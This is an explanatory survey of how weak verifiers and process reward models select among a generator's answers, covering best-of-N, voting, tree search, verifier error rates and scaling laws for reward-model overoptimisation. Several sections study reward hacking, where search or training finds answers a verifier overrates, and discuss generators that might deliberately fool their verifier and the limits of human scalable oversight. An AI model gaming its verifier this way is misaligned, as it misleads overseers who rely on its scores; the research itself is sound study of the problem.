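# Weak verifiers and process reward models guiding stronger generators in inference-time search

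## How a verifier selects among a generator's answers

A language model writes by randomly drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers, one right and one wrong. In inference-time search, a model called the generator produces many answers, or many candidate next steps, and a verifier scores or accepts them so that the system can choose among them. The verifier can be a second neural network, a language model prompted to act as a judge, a set of tests for a program, or a proof checker. "Inference" here means running a finished model, as opposed to training it, so the method uses extra computing time during that run to improve accuracy.

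The verifier often uses less compute than the generator or is less capable. It has to score every candidate, so the compute it uses on each one adds up, and for the hardest tasks there may be no verifier available that is more capable than the generator.

### Coverage

If a generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, at least one of N tries is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000.

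Putting the average success rate into the formula greatly overestimates coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalyzed the same samples and found an average success rate of 27% per try. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

A perfect verifier would achieve accuracy equal to coverage, but real selection methods can fall far short of that. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the largest gain from any of three common selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The samples included correct answers that the methods failed to select. Results were much better where tests could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with their own test suites, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of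 the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest selection rule, majority voting or self-consistency, uses no verifier. It takes the final answer from each sample and returns the most frequent one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tested it with up to 40 samples per question. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method works because different sound lines of reasoning converge on the same answer, while faulty ones tend to scatter. If the generator's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to return it. Majority voting also needs answers that can match exactly, so it can't be used for most essays and proofs.

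With a verifier, three rules are common:

- Accept-or-reject resampling (rejection sampling) draws one answer at a time and returns the first that the verifier accepts. If the verifier gives scores, "accept" means a score above some threshold.
- Best-of-N draws N answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score.
- Weighted voting adds up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Like best-of-N, it is a form of reranking, which means reordering finished answers by score.

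These rules can select different answers. Suppose six samples end in 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9, and receive scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. Majority voting returns 12, and best-of-N returns 9. Weighted voting returns 15, because the scores total 0.8 for 12, 1.3 for 15 and 0.9 for 9. Best-of-N uses only the highest score, so a single overrated answer can make it choose wrongly.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares resampling with best-of-N mathematically. Under weak assumptions, resampling is more accurate for the same average compute, but both methods approach the same accuracy as compute grows without limit. In practice, it is hard to use resampling because the number of draws a question will take is unknown in advance and the draws are hard to run in parallel.

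### Outcome scores and process scores

A learned verifier is usually called a reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) reads the problem and a complete solution and returns one number. A process reward model (PRM) returns a number for each step, given the problem and the steps before it. Ranking finished solutions with a PRM requires reducing the step scores to one number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the last score, the lowest score and the product as common choices. The choice can change a solution's score considerably. If the steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the solution gets 0.9 using the last score, 0.2 using the lowest and about 0.15 using the product.

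The meaning of a step score also depends on how developers trained the PRM. Some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right final answer from that point. These scores can differ because a step can be valid without helping to reach the answer.

Verifiers also differ in how they produce a score. Many reward models are language models in which developers have replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score directly. Others write out a check in ordinary language before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues describe one that works through a solution step by step and then uses the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" as its score. They find that verifiers that write out their checks typically select better than direct scorers built on the same base model, at least on some reasoning tasks, but these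 verifiers are slower and cost more to run.

### Searching over steps

A PRM can score a solution before it is complete. Beam search uses these scores to keep a small number of partial solutions, say four. The generator proposes several continuations of each, say four, the PRM scores all sixteen, and the system keeps the best four. The cycle repeats until the solutions are finished. Beam search never returns to a discarded branch, so if a good early step scores too low to be kept, the search loses every solution that would have followed from it.

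Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through the Go program AlphaGo, can go back. It builds a tree of partial solutions and repeats four phases, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out for language models:

1. Selection walks down the existing tree. At each point s it takes the step a with the largest value of Q(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)). Q is the estimated future reward of the step, N(s) counts visits to the point, N(s,a) counts how often the search has taken that step, and c is a constant.
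2. Expansion has the generator write new candidate steps at the end of the path.
3. Simulation plays a solution out from there to estimate its reward.
4. Backpropagation passes the result up the path and updates the estimates along it.

The square-root term grows for steps that the search has rarely tried, so the search returns to branches that looked poor at first. The reward comes from a verifier, which can be an ORM or a test applied to finished solutions, or a PRM applied to intermediate steps. If the verifier overrates some kind of step, the Q values for those steps will be too high and the search will use more of its compute on them.

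### Error rates

Three rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. The true positive rate is the probability that it accepts a correct answer. The true negative rate is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The false positive rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, or one minus the true negative rate.

Iyengar measured these for a pool of eight language models acting as judges on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Applied to 1,000 answers from an imaginary generator that is right 30% of the time, those rates give the following counts:

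| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 279 | 21 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 355 | 345 | 700 |

Of the 634 accepted answers, 279 are correct, or 44%. That is the accuracy of accept-or-reject resampling here, and a larger budget does not raise it. More draws make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, while the mix of right and wrong among accepted answers stays the same. In general, with generator accuracy π, true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the accuracy is πT / (πT + (1 − π)F). A generator that is right 80% of the time would reach 88% with the same judge, supposing the judge's error rates stayed put. (They may not. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Iyengar found that the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question.)

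A verifier that gives scores accepts a different share of right and wrong answers at each threshold. A stricter threshold lets through fewer of both, and the ROC curve traces this trade-off. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a given question, the generator's accuracy and this curve determine the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-N. Accuracy depends on the lenient end of the curve when there are few samples and on the strict end when there are many, so a trial with few samples is weak evidence of how the same verifier will perform with many.

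### Search compared with training

The same scores can also be used for training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely on later questions. Search does not change the weights. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward in search as a temporary signal that guides work on a single problem.

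Search is also vulnerable to the verifier's errors. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and Dorner and colleagues show that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best trained generator produces answers in the same proportions as accept-or-reject resampling. In the table above, the generator has learned nothing about the judge, yet the judge overrates all 355 wrong answers that got through. Selection by score favours such answers whether or not the generator's weights change, and with some verifiers accuracy rises and then falls as the number of samples grows.

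### Four senses of "weak"

Researchers call a verifier weak when it has few parameters, takes little compute to run, could not solve the problems itself, or makes many errors. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), for instance, uses the word in the last sense. Its weak verifiers produce many false positives, and the weakest accepts every program it receives.

A verifier can judge well even if it is small or cannot generate answers itself. A suite of unit tests has no parameters and cannot write code, but it may still judge programs well. Among learned verifiers, size is also a poor guide to how well they judge. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 verifiers on 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians labeled each step, and each verifier's score was the average of its true positive and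 true negative rates, so random guessing would score 50. The PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 56, while the much smaller general-purpose model gpt-oss-20B scored 75. The smaller model ran at its highest reasoning setting, where it writes at length before each verdict, so a verifier with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to run. It did clearly worse at its lowest setting.

### Why a weaker judge might be enough

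The hope behind weak verifiers is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku against the rules, but filling in the grid takes search. *RLVE* (2025) uses this gap to build practice problems for language models. A program can create a sudoku by hiding cells of a finished grid, and can check any answer, without being able to solve the puzzle. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which anyone can test quickly. That example is weaker than the sudoku, because a few minutes of clicking would show that photos load but would miss a security hole.

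Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can solve it can also check an answer, by solving the question and comparing. When there are many correct answers, checking may be harder. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

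Evidence from simple settings suggests that trained models can recognize good answers they cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that small language models learned to tell valid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, from invalid ones without learning to produce valid ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that language models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own even when they cannot match them.

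Verification is much less reliable on hard proofs. Pandit and colleagues had each of the three generators check its own solutions, and on most problems the share of steps it judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as reason for optimism that a verifier can be weaker than the generator. But this test is easy to pass, because a verifier that approved every step would match the generator's success rate, and one that caught more real errors than it raised false alarms would beat it. The weaker verifiers in the study approved nearly every step, with true positive rates near 100% and true negative rates near zero. Verifiers that were better at solving such problems also tended to rank higher, which suggests that checking hard proofs requires some minimum solving ability.

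The same question matters for human oversight of AI, because people increasingly have to judge work from systems that are better at the task than they are. Safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight. A reader who could never have found a proof but must decide whether to trust it is a weak verifier in the sense of ability. That reader can still do the job if checking stays easier than solving. But if weak human judges behave like the weak verifiers on olympiad proofs, their approval will be very weak evidence that the work is correct. People have an advantage over most verifiers in these experiments because they can ask questions, use tools and take more time. But the experimenters can count a verifier's mistakes against reliable labels, and a person judging work beyond their own ability usually has no such labels.

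## A small verifier on grade-school mathematics

Solutions to grade-school math problems are easy to label reliably, because each problem has one numerical answer that a program can compare with a key. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used such labels to train a verifier for language models' solutions, and much of the later work on best-of-N follows their design. A 2020 storytelling system had already ranked sampled text using the preferences of human workers, and another group was training a combined generator and ranker for math problems at the same time as Cobbe and colleagues.

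The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, mainly those with 6 billion (6B) and 175 billion (175B) parameters. These models often made mistakes on multi-step problems and could not recover from a bad step. Finetuning, or further training on worked solutions, improved accuracy only slowly as model size increased. By a naive extrapolation, a finetuned model would need 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

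### Training on 100 solutions per problem

The problem set, GSM8K, has about 8,500 human-written word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, Jeff and Brad divide $100 and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so Jeff gets $80. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% contain serious errors.

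They built the verifier in three stages:

1. They finetuned a generator for two passes through the training problems.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right. That gives about 750,000 labeled solutions.
3. They trained a separate model, the verifier, for one pass through these solutions to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

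The generator was trained only briefly to preserve coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries. With more passes over the training data, its accuracy on a single try kept improving, but coverage dropped sharply. The generator became overconfident, so its samples grew more alike.

The training labels depend only on the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through a mistake counts as correct, so some of the training data teaches the verifier to accept bad reasoning. These labels make the verifier an outcome reward model (ORM), but it makes a prediction after every token as well as at the end. It learned more slowly at first than a verifier that scored only the finished solution, but ended up more accurate. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the extra predictions push the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing correct answers.

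### A boost worth 30 times the parameters

At test time, the system used best-of-N with 100 solutions per problem. With the full training set, a 6B generator and a 6B verifier slightly outperformed a finetuned 175B model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues say this boost is about the same as that from a 30-fold increase in model size.

At test time, writing 100 solutions with one 6B model and scoring them with another takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the 175B model, assuming that computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters. Verification brought no benefit when the training set was small, probably because the verifier memorized the answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

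The generator and verifier were normally the same size. When the researchers varied the two sizes separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the generator, which the researchers took as a sign that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than check solutions thoroughly.

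That reading is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. A larger generator writes more correct solutions, which helps any verifier, so the result could come mostly from better candidates. Later experiments have paired many generators with many verifiers. One of the paper's sample solutions is suggestive, though. On the problem about Jeff and Brad, the 6B verifier's top choice out of 100 solutions gave Jeff a $400 share of $100, while the 175B system got the problem right. The samples are slightly cherry-picked, but a verifier that made a basic check of the answer against the question would have rejected that solution.

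### Accuracy fell after 400 candidates

The 6B verifier was weak in that it was small and made errors that a larger search could find. Accuracy rose as the number of candidate solutions grew to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search.

Every candidate came from the same generator with the same settings. The generator had no access to the verifier's scores, and nobody was trying to fool the verifier. But a larger pool is more likely to contain a rare wrong solution that the verifier badly overrates. The paper offers this as an interpretation of a single curve and does not test it, though later work has derived conditions under which such a turning point appears. The researchers used 100 candidates for most of their experiments because that captured most of the benefit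 with a modest amount of compute.

They also found that letting several of the highest-scoring solutions vote on the final answer was a partial remedy. An overrated solution then wins only if enough other high-scoring solutions share its answer. With 100 candidates, accuracy was best when only the top three to five voted. With 3,200, it was best when about the top 30 voted, a smaller share of the candidates (about 1%, compared with 3–5%).

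### Having a correct answer and picking it

Brown and colleagues ran their 10,000-sample experiment on GSM8K and MATH, using the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3-Instruct. They selected answers by majority voting, best-of-N and weighted voting, the last two with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked highly on a leaderboard for judging reasoning. Coverage passed 95%, but the accuracy of all three selection methods leveled off at around 100 samples. Beyond that point, accuracy did not fall markedly, as it had in the 2021 experiment, but it barely improved.

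A selection method's accuracy is coverage multiplied by the probability of picking a correct answer when the pool contains one. On MATH with the 8B model, the method that improved most picked correctly on about 49% of covered problems at 100 samples and 42% at 10,000 (its accuracy divided by coverage). Coverage rose by over 15 points, but the lower pick rate cancelled nearly all of the gain. The difference between coverage and selected accuracy, which *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the generation-verification gap, grew from 42 points to 57.

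The pick rate falls because the problems that extra samples add are ones the generator rarely solves. If a generator solves a problem once in 5,000 tries, a large pool will probably contain a correct answer among thousands of wrong ones, but a majority vote won't select an answer that rare. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the generator's most likely answer is correct. In the GSM8K samples that Brown and colleagues released, voting levels off at 87% for the 8B model and 97% for the 70B model, although coverage is at or near 100% for both.

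The most likely answer can win a vote without a majority. Bay and Yearick also analyzed 256 samples per problem from a 1-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet voting reached 45% accuracy because the wrong answers often differed from one another. Coverage was 88%.

A verifier evaluates the content of solutions rather than just counting them, so in principle it can pick out a rare correct one. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which the 8B model had reached the correct answer and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems the model seldom solved. The reward model therefore had the information it needed to pick out correct solutions, but failed to use it.

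Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, measured how this failure depends on the number of correct candidates. They trained a verifier on final-answer labels, as in the 2021 experiment, and built it from the same 7-billion-parameter base model as the generator. On 441 hard geometry problems, going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but weighted voting only went from 37.9% to 38.0%. When just one of the 16 candidates was correct, best-of-N found it 14.8% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random choice, so the verifier helped but usually gave a wrong solution the top score. Weighted voting did worse, at 4.9%, because a lone correct answer has to outweigh the combined scores of repeated wrong answers. With three or more correct candidates, weighted voting succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with about 68% for best-of-N. Both methods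 do worst with one or two correct candidates, which is usually all there are when a problem is covered only after more sampling.

Coverage can also overstate what a generator has solved. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 examine 195 geometry solutions with correct final answers, and it judged the reasoning supported in only 12. It may have been too strict, since about 12% of its rejections involved facts that the written problem did not specify, but human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. On hard problems, then, it seems that a good part of the gap can come from correct answers with unsound derivations. A verifier that rejects those solutions loses accuracy on the benchmark even though it judged the reasoning correctly.

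### The gap in newer models

Newer models have surpassed both GPT-3 and Llama 3, and GSM8K is now too easy to be of much use for studying selection. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), going from 32 to 128 samples on GSM8K raised best-of-N accuracy from 94.5% to 95.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and lowered it from 90.0% to 89.6% with Math-Shepherd, an older PRM. The gap between the two verifiers was at least 4.5 points, while quadrupling the samples changed accuracy by less than one point.

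Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measured the gap on GSM-Plus, a harder set made by altering GSM8K problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote the solutions. A judge of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B, either assessed each solution separately or compared them in pairs. The figures are percentages of problems:

| | 1 sample | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
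|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 49.1 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 83.6 |
| Majority vote | 49.1 | 49.6 | 59.7 | 66.9 |
| Judge, one at a time | – | 57.0 | 61.2 | 62.8 |
| Judge, in pairs | 49.1 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 75.5 |

Scoring solutions one at a time stopped helping because the judge gave too many of them the same top score. Ties for first place rose from 56% of problems with two samples to 93% with eight. Comparing solutions in pairs produced finer distinctions and recovered more than three-quarters of the improvement a perfect verifier would have achieved. However, judging used 98% of all the tokens the system processed.

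A better way of using the same small judge can therefore close much of the gap, though this result does not carry over everywhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches per task and choose among them. It solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with a single-attempt rate of 67.0% and coverage of 79.0%. A simpler pairwise method recovered between 27% and 69% of the available improvement, depending on which of four models wrote the patches. On CommonGen, where the model must write a sentence using required words, selection with pairwise comparisons lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0%.

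There is a gap on longer tasks as well. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks. Their own system, which uses a language model to choose among attempts, scored 86.5%. The two numbers come from different pools of attempts, so their difference is only a rough measure of what better selection could add.

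A verifier can help very little when a generator's answers rarely differ. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) drew five answers per question from Qwen3.6-35B on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. All five answers were identical in 87.5% of cases, and perfect selection would have raised accuracy only 3 points above that of the first answer. One language-model selector chose a correct answer in 5 of the 18 cases where the first answer was wrong and a later one was right. But it also replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 15 of 283 cases, so it did worse than always taking the first answer.

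Even when the answers differ, a judge may add little to a vote. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 292 sets of three answers to competition mathematics problems from five inexpensive reasoning models. Each model judged its own three answers, with the first available answer used if the judging failed, and this produced a correct answer in 186 cases. Majority voting produced 182, and leaving out the judge cut the cost by 12–21%.

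## Measuring overoptimisation with a known true reward

Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall after 400 candidates, but they measured only one verifier's curve, on problems with an answer key. Most requests to a chat model have no answer key, so the measure is whether people would prefer the answer, and tracing a small decline across thousands of candidates takes a great many human labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) made an early attempt, selecting summaries from up to 2,048 candidates. Selecting by ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary, did much worse than selecting by a learned reward model. The results suggested that it also degraded much faster as the number of candidates grew.

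### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model in place of human judges. The score from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model is the true reward by definition. The verifiers are reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the gold model's labels instead of people's, and their score is the proxy reward. Since the gold model can score any answer cheaply, the researchers could compare the two rewards at every level of search. Overoptimisation begins where the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

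To make the training data, a generator wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which were reserved for testing. The verifiers are weak because they are small or lightly trained imitations of the gold model, which defines quality. The main generator was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that this generator's average score is zero.

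One of the paper's samples asks what is full of holes but still holds water. A verifier with 12 million parameters chose these answers:

| Candidates | Selected answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

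With 10 candidates, the search selected the right answer, but it later replaced it with worse ones. However, the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. Results on single questions are noisy. The paper's curves average over many questions, which reduces the noise but does not remove faults in the gold model.

The design therefore leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. In a forum summary of the paper, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Leo Gao (posting as leogao) said that this gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. The choice of gold model can also affect the conclusions. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models using two kinds of judge, and a 32-billion-parameter gold model favored the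 same kind of judge in seven of eight settings. When a different large model compared stories from two of those settings, it preferred that kind in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

### KL divergence as a measure of search pressure

For best-of-N, the number of candidates is a natural measure of search pressure, but it has no direct counterpart in methods such as reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the generator's output. It is the average of ln(p/q) over the answers the search returns, where p is the probability that the search returns a given answer and q is the probability that the generator writes it in one ordinary draw. The unit is the nat. If a search returned only answers from the top thousandth of the generator's output, each would be 1,000 times likelier than in an ordinary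 draw, and the divergence would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

Best-of-N is slightly gentler than that, because the winner does not always come from the top 1/N. Its divergence is

log N − (N − 1)/N.

The derivation assigns each answer a rank u, the share of the generator's output that scores no higher. A single draw's rank is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of N draws has a rank below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of an answer of rank u by N·u^(N−1), the derivative of u^N. The logarithm of this factor is log N + (N − 1)·log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/N, so the logarithm averages log N − (N − 1)/N, which is the formula. This is about 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000.

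The formula does not depend on how good the verifier is. A verifier that gave each answer an arbitrary fixed score would shift the output just as far without improving its quality.

The derivation assumes that the generator almost never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a generator has two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples the search draws. Their proof guarantees that the formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely answer is much less than 1. Long answers usually meet this condition at moderate N. At N = 60,000, every answer would have to be rarer than one in several billion, and "A sponge" is surely more common than that. The formula may therefore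 overstate the optimisation pressure on short questions at the largest N in the experiment.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the true reward and to damage it. Stylistic changes that affect neither reward still add to the divergence, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding few nats. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted true reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that human judges rated the two methods' summaries similarly at the same average proxy reward, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model.

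### The curve and its peak

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the size of the change, so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. Gao and colleagues call this distance d. Under best-of-N, they found that the average true reward closely follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the verifier. α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further search reduces it. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the true reward peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, the selected answer is on average no better than a single random draw.

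Since d grows very slowly with N, the peak is broad. Suppose that a verifier's constants put the peak at N = 1,000. The formula then gives:

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 74% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 97% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 91% |

A researcher who stopped at 10,000 candidates could easily mistake this curve for a plateau. Drawing 100 candidates instead of 1,000 would save 90% of the compute and lose only 5% of the gain. But if a worse verifier's curve peaked at N = 10, the same formula would give best-of-1,000 a slightly lower true reward than a single random answer.

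The researchers settled on the formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000. It then accurately predicted the results of new best-of-N runs with up to 60,000 candidates. This is much better evidence than a good fit to existing data, since many curves with two adjustable constants can fit a single hump. The formula is still empirical, though, and the test covered about 4 additional nats.

The proxy reward was harder to fit than the true reward, and none of the formulas tried fitted it well. It kept rising over the range where the true reward fell. Developers can usually see only the proxy reward, so they can't tell when the true reward has peaked. Estimating α and β requires at least some true labels.

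### Larger verifiers and more comparisons

The researchers fixed the generator at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. As the verifier grew, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. β fell, so larger verifiers allowed more search before the true reward declined. The researchers could also predict the peak true reward from the verifier's size.

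More training data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only beyond a minimum. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, verifiers of every size did barely better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, while 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. Beyond the threshold, larger verifiers generally improved faster, but they did not get past it with noticeably less data. (The researchers were cautious about that last result, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.)

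Gao and colleagues guessed that a verifier's error on held-out comparisons would capture the combined effect of its size and training data, so that two verifiers with the same error would be equally robust to search. They found only weak support for this. Raychev and colleagues give a reason to doubt it, at least when the scores are used to train a generator. They saved copies of one judge at several points in its training. Training with a copy that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of held-out pairs produced a better story writer than training with a later copy that agreed on 82.3%. Held-out pairs measure how well a verifier judges ordinary answers, but optimization pushes toward unusual ones.

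### A larger generator gained less but did not overoptimise more

A stronger generator might find a weak verifier's mistakes sooner. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both scored by the 12-million-parameter verifier. The larger generator had 500 times as many parameters as the verifier.

The larger generator's answers were better from the start, and selection improved them less. But the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both generators, so under best-of-N it peaked at almost the same number of candidates. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the gap between proxy and true reward, which measures how far the verifier's scores overstate quality, was also nearly the same for both. The larger generator therefore did not exploit the verifier's errors more than the smaller one did. Repeating the experiment with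 a 3-billion-parameter verifier gave similar results.

For best-of-N this is less odd than it sounds, because the generator's size affects the result only through the answers it writes. A larger generator's better answers leave less room for improvement, but they don't necessarily include more answers that the verifier overrates. The researchers were more surprised by the reinforcement-learning result. They suggest that result may arise because a larger model only imitates the human demonstrations more accurately and does not optimise harder against the verifier.

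The evidence is thin, since it comes from two generator sizes, and leogao called it "very preliminary". Later work on training has given mixed results:

- Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. They counted how often it newly credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. That share began near 39% and rose by about 25 points for generators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike, which supports the earlier finding.
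- Raychev and colleagues held the judge at 4 billion parameters. With a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter story writer reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with 320 for the 4-billion one. With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger writers simply did better. They measured time in training steps, so the larger writer may have moved further with each step.
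- Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the opposite pattern. Their 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost at once, and their 6.9-billion one was less prone to it. Their method has no separate verifier, however. The same network serves as generator and implicit reward model, so the smaller generator also came with a smaller judge.

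As far as anyone knows, none of these models deliberately tried to fool its verifier. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do so, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. The result is therefore weak evidence about a generator that can work out what its verifier will overrate.

### Why independent noise cannot cause the decline

Choosing the answer with the highest noisy score favours answers whose scores overestimate their true reward. In the simplest case, this explains why the selected answer's true reward is lower than its score, but not why true reward falls with more search.

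Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four kinds, and the one that concerns noise is regressional Goodhart. Let X be an answer's true reward, and let the proxy reward be X + Z, where Z is noise unrelated to X. If both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, the average true reward of answers with proxy reward c is

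E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Here E means average and Var means variance, a measure of spread. The final fraction is the share of the proxy reward's variance that comes from real quality, and it is always positive. A higher proxy reward therefore means a higher true reward on average, even if the proxy reward is mostly noise.

Suppose X and Z both have mean zero and variance 1, so the fraction is one half. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an average proxy reward of about 3.5 and an average true reward of about 1.8. With 1,000 candidates, these averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The verifier's score overstates quality by more than before, but the selected answer is still better on average. If the noise had nine times the variance of the quality, the true reward would still rise, but only by a tenth as much as the proxy reward.

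The measured true reward fell, so at least one assumption must be false. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extend the reassuring result to other noise in which extreme values are rare enough, and show that it can fail when extreme values are more common. They also think the independence assumption is probably false in practice.

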